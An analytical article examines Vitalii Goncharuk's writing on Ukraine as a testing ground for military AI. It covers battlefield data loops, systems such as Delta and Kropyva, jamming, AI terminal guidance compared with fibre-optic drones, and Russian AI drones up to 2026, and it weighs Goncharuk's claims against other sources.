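# Vitalii Goncharuk on Ukraine as a testing ground for AI in war

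## Who Goncharuk is and where they have written about the war

Vitalii Goncharuk, who publishes in English as Vitaliy Goncharuk, is a technology entrepreneur from Odesa who chaired the Ukrainian government's expert committee on artificial intelligence until 2022. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February of that year, Goncharuk has written about how both armies use AI and what other countries should learn from it. These texts describe Ukraine as a testing ground where engineers get combat data and quick feedback that a test range would not give them, and where heavy radio jamming gives both sides a reason to build drones that can fly and strike without a pilot. Goncharuk also concludes that in such a war it will be very hard to keep the principle that a person must approve each use of force. Campaigners against autonomous weapons dispute this conclusion.

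Goncharuk's background is in civilian navigation software. After training in applied mathematics and business administration, they founded Augmented Pixels in Palo Alto, California, in 2011. According to Rebellion Research's *Ai in Ukraine* (2021), the company sold software for simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), which builds a map of the surroundings from sensor data and at the same time works out where in that map the device is. Augmented-reality glasses need this to pin a virtual object to a real table. A drone that can locate itself by camera can do without a satellite signal, so Goncharuk was selling a civilian version of something that Ukrainian drone makers would later want badly. Qualcomm, the American chipmaker, bought the company in 2022, and Goncharuk then worked as a senior director of engineering until 2023, according to Cliffipedia's *Vitaliy Goncharuk*, a copy of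 the Wikipedia article. The conference AI Ukraine also credits Goncharuk with founding the largest computer vision conference in Eastern Europe. (Computer vision is AI that finds, classifies or follows objects in images and video.)

Goncharuk's public roles were unpaid. A short online biography, *Vitaliy Goncharuk*, lists a seat on the Council of Europe's ad hoc committee on AI in 2020 and 2021, and in the same years a post as adviser to Oleksii Reznikov, then a vice prime minister and later minister of defence. Goncharuk's main role was chairing the expert committee that advises the Ministry of Digital Transformation on AI development. The start date of that role is uncertain. The biography gives 2019 to 2022, but Goncharuk signed a wartime blog post, Futurium's *The War in Ukraine and AI Regulation*, as head of the committee "in 2020-2022". Goncharuk has also written that the ministry set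 up the committee in 2020, so 2020 is the more likely start. From 2022 to 2024 Goncharuk led the committee's working group on AI and security. Oleksii Molchanovskyi of the Ukrainian Catholic University now chairs the committee, according to the ministry's *AI Committee* page.

In *Vitaliy Goncharuk*, a profile on the mentoring site Mentoryio, Goncharuk reports investing in new defence start-ups since October 2022 to help Ukraine win, and sitting on the board of A1V Lab, a "venture builder" with interests in AI, augmented reality and security. In September 2025, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* quoted Goncharuk as chief executive of A19Lab. The article does not describe what A19Lab does, and the similar names do not establish a link between the two firms.

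For a year or more, Goncharuk invested in defence start-ups while leading a group that advised the Ukrainian state on where public and private money for defence AI should go. That need not make the advice bad, since many of the people who understand drone autonomy in a country at war also sell it. But Goncharuk writes as an adviser, an advocate and an investor, so it seems fair to discount the praise for Ukraine's start-ups a little and give more weight to claims that go against a defence investor's interests.

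### One drone flight, from launch to target

Much of the argument depends on what happens to a drone in the air, and a single flight is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

The process starts with finding a target. A reconnaissance drone may have filmed a vehicle, a satellite may have detected its tracks, and a soldier may have reported the noise of an engine. Data fusion combines such reports into one picture, which commanders and units view in a situational-awareness system, a shared and current map of friendly and enemy forces. Of these systems, Goncharuk most often discusses Ukraine's Delta, which came out of a Ministry of Defence centre.

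The unit then launches a first-person-view (FPV) drone, which is small and cheap. The pilot steers it through its camera, often straight into the target. This depends on two radio signals, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying the camera's picture back. An FPV pilot can find the route to the target largely by looking, whereas drones that fly long distances usually depend on satellite navigation such as GPS.

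Electronic warfare (EW) is the use of radio signals to jam, deceive or locate an enemy's communications, navigation and sensors. Noise on the command channel stops the pilot from steering the drone, and noise on the video channel cuts off the pilot's view. Jamming the satellite signal leaves the drone without a position, and a counterfeit signal can give it a wrong one. The final approach is often the hardest part of the flight, because defenders put jammers close to what they want to protect, and hills, trees and buildings weaken the link as the drone comes down.

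Jamming stops the pilot from receiving the camera's picture, but the drone still has it, so engineers turned to AI. Computer vision software on the drone can replace the lost satellite position by comparing the ground below with stored images. It can also do last-mile targeting, often called terminal guidance, in which the pilot marks a target while the link still works and the software keeps the drone on it for the remaining distance. Stepanenko (2025) lists overcoming jamming among the main things AI drones could do for either army in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a report for the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Stepanenko also notes that these drones still need an operator for tasks such as identifying a target, and generally need some communication with that operator.

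Fibre-optic drones are another solution to jamming, and they don't need AI. The drone unspools a thin cable as it flies, and commands and video pass through the cable, so a jammer has no radio link to cut. The pilot can see the video until impact.

Suppose our drone has no cable, loses its link a few hundred metres out and still hits the vehicle. There was a human in the loop in the usual sense, that a person must approve each decision to use force, because the pilot picked the vehicle before the link failed. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most systems on the Ukrainian front fall short of that. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington found significant progress in partial autonomy,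 particularly for aircraft, but described fully autonomous warfare as an aspiration and human oversight as still critical in decisions to engage.

### The texts and their readers

Goncharuk has not written a great deal about the war, and the pieces differ in how far they represent Goncharuk alone.

The blog post is probably the earliest. It appeared on Futurium, the European Commission's online platform for policy discussion, whose likely readers work on EU regulation. The post is undated, but Goncharuk wrote it after the invasion, and the signature lists a term that ended in 2022, so it dates from that year or later. It is a first-person opinion piece, angry in places. Goncharuk begins with a question people kept asking, which was what the expert committee was doing now that there was a war, and answers that it had certainly stopped making policy. Some members were in the trenches, including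 a lawyer, Serhiy Yarmolenko, who had joined in 2020. Others volunteered, worked for the authorities or advised the military on technology. Goncharuk then argues against applying peacetime AI rules to a country under attack, and ends by asking governments to keep people with conflicts of interest out of the regulatory process. As an investor in defence start-ups, Goncharuk would have some trouble meeting that standard.

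The working group's list of priorities, published by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine as *Regarding critical development priorities technologies of artificial intelligence* (2023; unofficial English title), recommends areas of defence AI for public and private investment over one to three years. It is therefore aimed at ministries, funds and companies. Goncharuk is one of fifteen people listed as members, under the spelling "Honcharuk", which is closer to the Ukrainian, and signs at the end as head. Because the list is the group's work, no single item can be assumed to be Goncharuk's personal view. The document is dated August 2023, although Goncharuk later placed the recommendations in September.

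Goncharuk's fullest statement is *Survival of the smartest* (2024), published by the Defense AI Observatory at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg, the university of the German armed forces. The Observatory tracks how armed forces use AI, and the same series includes a study of Russia, Zysk's *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, on which Goncharuk draws. In July 2024 Springer published a chapter under the same title, Goncharuk's *Survival of the Smartest* (2024), in *The Very Long Game* (2024), an open-access book of 25 country studies that the Observatory organised. The university's catalogue links the study to the chapter's identifier, so the two are better counted as one piece of evidence. Goncharuk writes here for officers, defence officials and scholars who want to compare countries, and the tone is much cooler than on Futurium. The chapter's newest facts date from late 2023, which limits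 its use now, since Russia only began to field fibre-optic drones in 2024.

The last source is a set of remarks in Euromaidan Press, an English-language Ukrainian outlet with a general readership abroad. A journalist selected the few sentences quoted, which left no room for qualifications. They contain the most surprising thing Goncharuk has said about the war, that Russia's cable had done better than AI targeting. The admission carries more weight because Goncharuk had built a company on camera-based navigation. Goncharuk made this judgement in September 2025. By October 2026, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), dozens of Ukrainian units were using an autonomous drone from a single manufacturer, The Fourth Law.

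### Ukraine's defence AI before the invasion

Goncharuk's account of the war starts before February 2022, when Ukraine had plenty of people who could build AI but its arms industry hardly used them.

On the civilian side, Goncharuk counts more than 7,000 AI engineers and about 27,000 graduates a year in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Ukraine had more AI companies than any other country in Eastern Europe, according to a 2020 ranking that Goncharuk cites, and Amazon, Google, Samsung and Lyft all had research and development offices there. The arms industry, by contrast, was mostly state-owned and dominated by the large state group Ukroboronprom, and only a handful of private manufacturers received government orders. A few state institutes that had always served Ukroboronprom and some dozens of private firms worked on AI for defence. The sector concentrated on traditional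 hardware, and its low prestige and reputation for corruption made it unattractive to engineers who could work for Google. In Goncharuk's judgement, it used AI only sporadically.

On 2 December 2020 the Cabinet of Ministers approved a national AI strategy (officially a "concept") that named defence as a field of use. It covered command and control, unmanned systems, demining, the analysis of intelligence and combat data, cyber defence and the simulation of battles. An implementation plan followed in 2021. Goncharuk recalls on Futurium that a year of public consultation revolved around privacy, ethics and human rights, and that the drafters removed much of the material on defence and cybersecurity to avoid complaints, which Goncharuk now regards as a mistake. The expert committee, which Goncharuk used to chair, was by their account the only government body with AI expertise at first, and before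 the war it spent its time on conferences and on training sessions for military staff and other agencies. Although this account comes from the committee's former chair, it is modest enough to be believable.

The word "sporadically" is the weak point in this account. Bondar (2024), in *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, another CSIS report, begins the history of Ukrainian military AI in 2014, when the war with Russia began in the east of the country. Bondar says two grassroots efforts, situational-awareness software and reconnaissance drones, laid the groundwork between then and 2022. Goncharuk knows this volunteer work well and gives volunteers much of the credit for what Ukraine managed in 2022. The volunteer group Army SOS created Kropyva, a system that helps gunners with their calculations. But Goncharuk treats volunteers as important mainly after the full-scale invasion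 began, when by Bondar's chronology they already had eight years of practice.

The difference matters for any government that wants to copy Ukraine. If engineers and a strategy document were enough, many countries could hope to do the same within months of being attacked. But if the early successes depended on eight years of volunteers learning from soldiers what was useful at the front, a country at peace would have much more to learn first, however many engineers it has. Bondar's version seems more convincing, and it fits how slowly the state itself moved. Goncharuk dates systematic government support for defence AI to 2023, and the Defence Ministry launched its own AI centre, A1, in March 2026, according to LB.ua's *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy* (2026).

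## How combat data and fast fielding made Ukraine a testing ground

According to Goncharuk, military AI improves faster in Ukraine than on a test range because of a cycle. Units film the battlefield, developers train models on the footage, soldiers use the resulting systems in combat, and developers learn what failed soon enough to fix it. The 2024 chapter describes these steps in different places, but they depend on one another.

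To train a program to spot tanks in drone video, for example, developers give it thousands of frames in which a person has drawn a box around each tank, and the program adjusts itself until its boxes match. Frames from a peacetime range would mostly show clean vehicles in the open, but crews at the front hide tanks under nets and branches, and the drone may be filming through smoke or at night. A program trained without such frames will miss many of those tanks. Once someone labels the missed tanks, those frames become training material for the next version. Goncharuk expects this kind of continuous training on battlefield data to improve Ukraine's defence AI significantly.

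Fast fielding matters because Russian forces adapt too. Executives in Ukraine's defence industry told Bondar that Russian forces used to take a month or more to adapt to a Ukrainian innovation, but that by late 2024 they might need only two or three days. If approval takes a year, the front will have changed many times before the system arrives.

The chapter also reports a much stronger opinion from unnamed "defense observers", that AI untested in Ukraine's combat environment will not be fit for purpose. Goncharuk does not endorse this opinion, but does claim that foreign developers use the war as a testbed and that Ukraine's experience could become a "future strategic currency" to share with allies. The observers go too far, because software that predicts when a truck will need repair could prove itself in any large army, and a detector trained on Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields would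 need new data for a different war. They do have a point about anything that has to work under Russian jamming.

### What goes into each system and what comes out

Delta takes in reports from drones, satellites, fixed cameras, sensors, scouts and allies. Informants in occupied territory also send reports through government apps and chatbots. Delta combines all of these into the shared map, which commanders use to plan operations and coordinate their units. The volunteer group Aerorozvidka started Delta in 2016, according to Bondar, and the Ministry of Defence took it over in 2023. A centre within the ministry now develops it.

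Kropyva is a narrower tool, used to direct artillery fire. A gunner enters the enemy's coordinates on a tablet or phone, often after a drone has located the target, and the software calculates the aim and sends it with the coordinates to the nearest available battery. According to Bondar, 90 to 95 per cent of Ukrainian artillery units use Kropyva. It can cut the time between order and strike to a tenth.

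Volunteers built both systems without machine learning, and developers started adding it to Delta only in 2024, at first to identify enemy forces in video and text. Goncharuk can count both as defence AI partly because he uses the definition in Ukraine's national strategy, which is broad enough to cover a good ballistic calculator. They are still relevant because they digitised the army's information, which developers later used to train models.

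By Goncharuk's account, data fusion software from the American company Palantir combined commercial satellite images with classified information from foreign intelligence services, and during the liberation of Kherson in 2022 it gave Ukraine accurate intelligence on where Russian forces were moving. NATO processed this information outside Ukraine and sent it to the Ukrainian command, so the example reflects the capabilities of Ukraine's allies as much as those of its own AI. The Insider's *General AI* (2026) reports that without such software, information sits in dozens of systems that often cannot exchange data quickly, and a commander may wait hours or days before acting.

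Primer, another American company, adapted a speech-to-text program to transcribe intercepted Russian radio traffic, which saves Ukrainian analysts long hours of listening. Goncharuk takes the Kherson example from the journalist David Ignatius and the Primer example from a 2023 study by Fontes and Kamminga.

Zvook, a Ukrainian company, may be the best illustration of the cycle. Its acoustic sensors pick up the sound of flying objects, and a neural network compares it with recordings of Russian weapons. The system then warns air defence crews and civilians of cruise missiles and drones. Zvook trained the network on recordings of most modern Russian weapons. A company in a country at peace probably could not have made those recordings.

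### Did Delta help to sink the *Moskva*?

Goncharuk credits Delta with a "pivotal role" in destroying the cruiser *Moskva*, flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, in April 2022. He writes that Delta let the military command assess the situation quickly and decide to strike. His only source for this account is Krasnomovets (2022).

A detailed reconstruction, Ukrainska Pravda's *Sinking the Moskva* (2022), does not mention Delta. Its journalists conducted dozens of interviews with people from the Ukrainian military, who said that thick low cloud had hidden the ship from aircraft, drones and optical satellites. The missile operator had only a basic radar, which normally detects targets up to 18 kilometres away. At about four in the afternoon it showed something very large some 120 kilometres offshore. The interviewees said the weather had made this possible by trapping the radar signal between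 the clouds and the water. After thinking and consulting for several minutes, the operator ordered the launch of two missiles. Some Western media instead reported that Ukraine had asked NATO to confirm the ship's coordinates, and others that an American patrol aircraft had supplied them.

Delta may still have played a part. One military source told Ukrainska Pravda that Ukraine had been able to see the ship by satellite all along, and officers may have looked at a shared map during those minutes of consultation. Secrecy could also explain why nobody mentioned it. But Goncharuk gives too little evidence for calling Delta "pivotal". Even if Delta did help, the sinking is not evidence for military AI, because Delta had no AI until two years later.

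### What made the cycle faster

In 2022 volunteers and private companies collected data and trained neural networks to recognise weapons. The state had little involvement in this work and continued to produce conventional arms. Engineers were easier to recruit than in peacetime because defence work gave them an alternative to serving at the front.

The developers were also close to their users. Bondar describes technical workshops near the front line or inside military units, including vans for repairing drones, where company engineers can watch their systems in combat. Soldiers can complain directly to people able to change the software. Bondar considers this direct contact one of the most significant reasons for Ukraine's speed. Software benefits most because a company can update code without finding new components or changing a production line.

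From 2023 the government began to remove obstacles. Goncharuk writes that certifying a drone used to take about a year and now takes one or two months. Bondar reports that the Ministry of Defence set up an Innovation Development Accelerator to cut the time needed to bring weapons and equipment in general into service from more than two years to about 45 days, but does not say how often the ministry meets that target. The government also raised the profit margin it allows drone makers from 1 to 25 per cent and stopped requiring companies to get Security Service approval to import drones and components.

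Public money came through Brave1, a platform the government launched in 2023 to connect developers with the armed forces and investors. That year it awarded 84 grants worth $1.53 million for AI and other technologies. By September 2024, according to Bondar, the total had reached 299 grants worth $6.5 million, or about $22,000 each. These sums were very small compared with the roughly $1.4 billion Ukraine budgeted for buying drones in 2024. Brave1 also gave start-ups military advice and opportunities to test their products, which probably helped them more than the grants did.

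Goncharuk's working group wanted the state to go further. Its recommendations, published by Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation in August 2023, fall into seven groups. Five cover uses of AI: drones and robots, disinformation, logistics, mine clearance and cybersecurity. The other two mostly concern combat data and testing. The working group asked for simpler procedures for getting data from the battlefield, easier combat testing for Ukrainian and foreign companies, common data standards, and training datasets that companies could use. It warned that Russia had announced more than a billion dollars of investment in AI, and that without similar funding Ukraine would find it very difficult to compete in two or three years.

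### Where the cycle broke down

Goncharuk acknowledges several weaknesses. Developers work to different standards, so connecting their systems is slow. Many products are immature, and an army that adopts them early may pay more to run them later. Ministries, companies and volunteers need to coordinate better. Manufacturers also had to negotiate with the government for the combat data that the whole cycle depends on.

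Bondar's study for CSIS, published in November 2024, is harsher. It found that the military was testing many AI systems but had fully deployed few of them, and that most of those in use supplied information or support. No long-term strategy guided the work. Bondar blames the government's limited management capacity and political leaders' inexperience with complex warfare. The state arms group had announced plans for an AI unit, but its own people said nothing had come of them. Ukraine was also short of computing power and of experienced specialists for classified projects.

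The United States was sending drones as aid and American start-ups were donating more, but the study found that nobody had set up a system for collecting reports on how well they performed. The drones' makers may have learned very little from their use in combat, which complicates the idea of Ukraine as a testing ground for foreign companies. A foreign company needs its own people near the units, or somebody who will report the failures. This makes Goncharuk's observation that international firms were opening service and development centres in Ukraine more important than it looks.

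Goncharuk and Bondar broadly agree on how the cycle works but disagree about how much AI had contributed to the war. Goncharuk calls it the first war in which AI became "a critical component of success". Bondar's more cautious view is better supported, because it draws on interviews with brigade commanders and company executives, and because several of Goncharuk's leading examples are ordinary software or services from abroad.

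### Opening the data in 2026

Access to data has changed most since then. In March 2026 the cabinet adopted a resolution that lets Ukrainian companies and international partners train models on battlefield data, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026). In August the defence ministry opened its training platform, Avengers Labs, to Ukrainian defence companies.

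The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* says the platform holds 5 million annotated frames, most of them from Delta. The frames show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and several kinds of drone. A company applies online, and the ministry checks, among other things, that it is not under sanctions and that its owners and managers have no ties to Russia. Successful applicants sign a licence. For these data, at least, published rules have replaced the negotiations that Goncharuk described.

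Brave1 has a second platform, the Dataroom, which was developed with Palantir. Companies use it to train models to recognise aerial targets. More than 100 companies had access by June 2026, and dozens of AI and computer vision systems were in active use at the front, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.

According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, a detection system trained on the Avengers data processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. The ministry does not give a false-alarm rate, so the detection figure is hard to interpret. A system could detect 70 per cent of tanks and also mistake many tractors for tanks. The volume of video is better evidence that Ukraine has moved beyond trials since 2024, because an army would not run that many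 streams through a program just to test it.

Foreign governments have now joined. Livingstone's *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (2026) reports that Britain was the first, in September 2026, and invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform. The companies work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. Ukraine also anonymises the data and delays their release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. Denmark followed in November, also without direct access to the dataset, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine and Denmark launch strategic cooperation in defence AI* (2026). The delay is sensible, but it means that these partners train on data from a battlefield that may have changed since. They also still have to get a product to a Ukrainian unit to find out how it fails.

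The Defence Ministry's AI centre, A1, tries to bring developers and military units closer together within the state by employing its own developers and having soldiers test what they build. It is still testing SPECTR, a system that analyses battlefield data, automates headquarters work and predicts Russian manoeuvres, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine's New SPECTR AI Platform Aims to Outsmart Russian Forces*. A1's chief executive, Danylo Tsvyok, told LB.ua in June 2026 that AI is valuable if it makes strikes faster and more accurate, but that the centre and the units were still working out how to measure this. Asked about manufacturers' complaints that soldiers sometimes withhold data because they do not know whether they may share it, Tsvyok replied that soldiers acting within their duties and access rights had no reason to worry. He would not say precisely which areas A1's projects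 cover, so outsiders cannot yet judge whether they amount to the strategy that Bondar found missing.

### What richer countries could learn

Goncharuk closes the chapter by advising "even advanced countries" not to underestimate crowdsourcing, open-source technology, decentralisation and volunteer effort, which mature institutions tend to overlook. He also advises them to study how such efforts could contribute to defence innovation at home.

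Delta's history is the best argument for this. The military had an official project called Dzvin that promised similar capabilities, but bureaucracy and corruption held it back. The armed forces formally introduced Dzvin in 2022, and military officials have since told Bondar that it is irrelevant and that Delta is the standard. Volunteers had offered the army 11 new systems for situational awareness and battle management between 2014 and 2022, so units could ignore the ones that did not help them. Crowdsourcing worked in a similar way, with citizens reporting Russian movements to the authorities, which gave the army observers where it had no troops. Students at the Ukrainian Catholic University also assembled images from public sources into a dataset that developers can use for early prototypes.

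Decentralisation also caused some of the trouble that Goncharuk describes. Teams that work separately produce incompatible systems, and many of the volunteer groups still depend on donations. They also could not have built Avengers Labs. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine argues that it would be virtually impossible for a private company to assemble a dataset of that size and quality, which is believable because most of the frames come from a system that the whole army uses. A richer country might therefore do best to let many small teams test tools with real units, adopt the ones that soldiers choose, and have the state set data standards early and keep the data in one place. A country at peace could do all of this and still lack combat footage, which Britain and Denmark have had to get from Kyiv.

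## How jamming pushes drones towards autonomy, and what happened instead

Drone makers want combat data partly because they need drones that still work when the enemy jams the radio. Goncharuk's 2024 chapter argues that both armies will have to build them. A piloted drone needs a radio link, and Russia jams so often that Goncharuk calls keeping the connection "unfeasible". Remote control also adds to the price of each drone. A drone that navigates and tracks its target by itself doesn't need this link, so it can strike where a piloted drone cannot. Once one army has many such drones, the other has to respond with its own.

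Goncharuk thought this could happen soon. Russia was expanding its production of drones and robots, and he wrote that autonomous robots with AI might come into mass use from 2025 to 2026 and bring a significant advantage on the battlefield. He presumably meant an advantage for Russia, because he then wrote that Ukraine was forced to compete.

The premise about jamming is sound. CSIS interviewed the American drone maker Skydio, whose older model used fixed radio frequencies because the US military had written its requirements for Iraq and Afghanistan, where there was little or no jamming. In Ukraine the drones lost contact with their pilots, and Skydio's reputation suffered. Ukraine's own jammers also frequently interfere with its drones, according to Vadym Sukharevskyi, the commander of its Unmanned Systems Forces.

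An army can respond to jamming without making its drones autonomous. It can make the radio link harder to jam, as the American company Shield AI did with the reconnaissance drones it delivered in 2024, which switched frequencies and transmitted at higher power. It can also replace the radio with a cable, as Russia did. Goncharuk's argument leaves out both options.

Goncharuk also suggests that autonomous systems may be immune to electronic warfare (EW). Jamming does not stop a drone's camera from working, but an army can still disguise the targets. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian aircraft in June 2025, Russian crews repainted their planes and put tyres on them so that a drone's software could not match them with its stored images. Stepanenko describes this in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws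 on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts.

### Navigation, guidance and the choice of target

"Autonomy" can mean that a drone navigates without satellites, follows a target a pilot has picked, or picks the target itself. Much of the disagreement about how far AI has come in this war comes from people using the word differently.

Navigation is the most mature autonomous function. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip of Russian jammers about 60 kilometres deep along the border, and some of the drones do so by navigating with cameras, according to CSIS. The Lyutyi, the drone reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, could still fly only parts of its route autonomously in early 2025, and an operator mostly steered the final approach. By October 2026, Ukrainian drones had attacked targets at least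 2,000 kilometres away several times, with AI helping them to hit precisely, according to 24 Kanal's *Striking at 2,000 kilometres* (2026).

Last-mile targeting reached the front on a smaller scale. Ukrainian companies sell it as a separate module that fits many kinds of drone. One of them, The Fourth Law, told CSIS that its module cost $50 to $100 and was already in serial production. In 2024 the armed forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones Ukraine built that year.

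Software that chooses the target was the furthest behind. Onboard programs had become better at recognising objects, and CSIS reports that their usual range in combat had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre. But recognising a tank is easier than deciding whether to attack it, and the study found that people still made that decision.

This makes one of Goncharuk's examples hard to accept as written. He says that the Saker Scout, a drone from a company that used to make vision systems for protecting crops, is in use for "autonomous target detection and engagement". Taken literally, that would make it an autonomous weapon, in service by the end of 2023. He gives no source for the claim and no figures for drones or strikes. He also says that neither army had officially acknowledged deploying fully autonomous weapons, and more than a year later CSIS still found none on the battlefield.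 The Saker Scout may well have detected targets by itself, but the chapter doesn't make clear whether it also attacked them without a person's approval, or how often.

Goncharuk's other example, Swarmer, makes software that lets one operator fly a group of drones. The company has raised money from a fund that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, helps to run. By September 2025 Ukrainian forces had flown more than a hundred missions with the software, according to Euromaidan Press. The drones decide among themselves which one strikes first, and adapt if one fails. This is real progress, although CSIS described Ukrainian swarming earlier that year as small-scale experiments. Swarming is also an awkward example for the argument that jamming pushes drones towards autonomy, because drones that coordinate in flight have to exchange messages, which a jammer may be able to interrupt too.

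### What guidance should have been worth

The best-known numbers in this debate come from the same CSIS study, which reports that autonomous navigation, defined to include last-mile guidance, raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. These figures rest on interviews in which several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that they were correct. Some of those companies sell guidance systems.

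Take the middle of each range. If 15 per cent of unguided drones hit, a unit needs on average 1 ÷ 0.15, or nearly seven drones, for each hit. At 75 per cent it needs 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3. Ten hits would therefore cost 67 drones without guidance and 13 with it. CSIS's own estimate is similar, at one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. (Oddly, the study sums this up as making strikes "three to four times more likely to succeed", which is true only if the unguided rate is near 20 per cent. From 15 to 75 is a factor of five.)

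The gain from guidance depends heavily on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled operators told CSIS that they succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, a pilot needs an average of two and a half drones per hit, so guidance would save only about one. It would help ordinary soldiers most, and they can learn to use it in less than a day.

Targeting software should also have saved money. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, told Euromaidan Press that a simple system adds about $150 to the cost of a drone. If the drone itself costs $500, each hit costs about $3,300 without guidance and about $870 with it. Even a poor system that raised the success rate from 15 to 20 per cent would just about pay for itself. If the people CSIS interviewed were right, units at the front should have badly wanted this software, yet many had lost interest in it by mid-2024.

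### Why soldiers lost interest

In September 2025 Goncharuk told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine's drone industry had largely focused on last-mile targeting, while Russia had chosen the simpler option of attaching fibre-optic cable to its drones and mass-producing them. He said the cable was "far more effective than AI-based targeting", which often failed in unusual situations. He expected AI's direct impact on the battlefield to stay "minimal for Ukraine", whereas Russia was investing and had the money and qualified people.

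Soldiers who spoke to the same outlet described those unusual situations, most of which sound quite ordinary. Bohdan, a pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, said that the software worked badly when a vehicle was driving over uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said that it had trouble with trees and could mistake a puddle with a metallic sheen for a vehicle. His unit found it most useful when the target was already burning and easy to see. CSIS had described one widely used system much more favourably, crediting it with precise hits on vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour.

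Cheap cameras explain part of the gap. The software depends on the camera's image, in which a distant truck may take up only a few pixels. According to Stepanenko, one Ukrainian manufacturer said in May 2025 that the cameras on FPV drones could not recognise a target 500 metres away, half the distance that CSIS had given as the average in combat.

Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the guidance company Twist Robotics, says that the first large-scale use of AI-guided drones in Ukraine came in March 2024 and that interest had collapsed by June. He blames a company that sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without any training. He says units configured them badly, the drones missed, and soldiers concluded that guidance in general did not work. Sakharchuk has a commercial reason to blame a cheaper rival, but his account fits how Ukrainian units buy equipment. Many choose and pay for upgrades themselves, and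 a pilot who has wasted money on one module will probably put the next $150 towards another drone.

The most important reason may be where Russia put its jammers. Last-mile targeting, in which software takes over for the last few hundred metres, makes sense if the jammer is next to the target, but it is of little use to a drone that never gets that far. Stepanenko reports that the head of a Ukrainian drone company said in the summer of 2024 that Russian forces were jamming along the front line, so pilots had trouble keeping the connection after launch. Stepanenko also reports another developer's complaint that small multi-rotor drones often could not get within range of a target at all.

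This might also reconcile the soldiers' complaints with the 70 to 80 per cent figure. The people CSIS interviewed may have been thinking of drones that had already locked on to a large vehicle in the open, and the soldiers of every drone they had launched. The study does not break its figures down by type of target or stage of flight, so this is a guess.

AI guidance worked better away from the front. Lyuba Shipovich, whose organisation Dignitas trains drone crews, told Euromaidan Press that it was most effective 40 to 120 kilometres from the front, against fixed and valuable targets such as radars and air defences. The risk of hitting one's own side is also lower there.

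### The cable as a rival

The cable keeps a human pilot in control until impact, and a human can deal with puddles and trees. Russian forces used fibre-optic drones in retaking most of the territory Ukraine had seized in Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. Stepanenko points out that armies have had wire-guided munitions for decades, and that the simplicity of the idea allowed Russia to scale it up.

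A drone that flies on a cable has to carry all of it, which takes up weight that could go to explosives or batteries, and can fly no further than the cable reaches. The cable can also snag or break. Each drone still occupies a pilot for the whole flight, and this limit matters most for Goncharuk's argument, because jamming was the most urgent reason to automate drones but never the only one. The officers and manufacturers who spoke to CSIS wanted above all to take soldiers out of direct combat, since Russia has so many more of them. Russia's Rubicon drone centre has also made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority. A developer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that with autonomous weapons one operator could direct strikes on several targets at once.

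Goncharuk's comparison matches what Stepanenko had found three months earlier. Stepanenko reported that, as of early June 2025, neither army had used AI drones at scale, and that both had run into trouble with machine vision and turned to fibre-optic drones. Russian drones had shown such problems before. In a video published in January 2024, a Lancet-3, an attack drone with an automatic lock-on mode, locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Neither Goncharuk nor Stepanenko gives a hit rate for fibre-optic drones, so "far more effective" remains a judgement, though both armies' turn to these drones supports it.

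Goncharuk thought Russia had both the budget and the people. Stepanenko also saw the budget, about three billion dollars for 407 companies in aircraft production in 2023 and 2024, but thought the government might slow volunteer developers down by bringing them under central control. Russia also had no equivalent of Delta to collect training data. For Ukraine, Stepanenko lists shortages of investment, computing power and experienced staff, which fits Goncharuk's pessimism.

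Stepanenko's report also contains an early sign that Russia was moving beyond fibre-optic drones. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described Russian drones flying in groups of up to six, with wings coloured differently so they could recognise one another. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 a day as a test. They navigated by the terrain and reportedly chose targets without an operator's input.

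### What changed in 2026

That description fits the V2U, which has since become the best-known Russian AI drone. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian forces intercepted one near Pokrovsk in October 2025, and that the V2U identifies and selects targets independently and can coordinate with dozens of others. In 2026 Russia added the Geran-4, which also has machine vision.

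Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare expert who advises President Volodymyr Zelenskyy on technology, said in September 2026 that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI-powered drones. According to Gwara Media (2026), he said Ukraine had started using AI to search for targets earlier and had its own prototypes, but Russia had scaled the technology very fast. He was most worried about the Molniya, the cheapest Russian drone, which now carried AI along the entire front. Ukraine's specialists, by contrast, had concentrated on analysing reconnaissance images. Russia did much the same with fibre-optic cable, taking a workable technology and producing it in large quantities.

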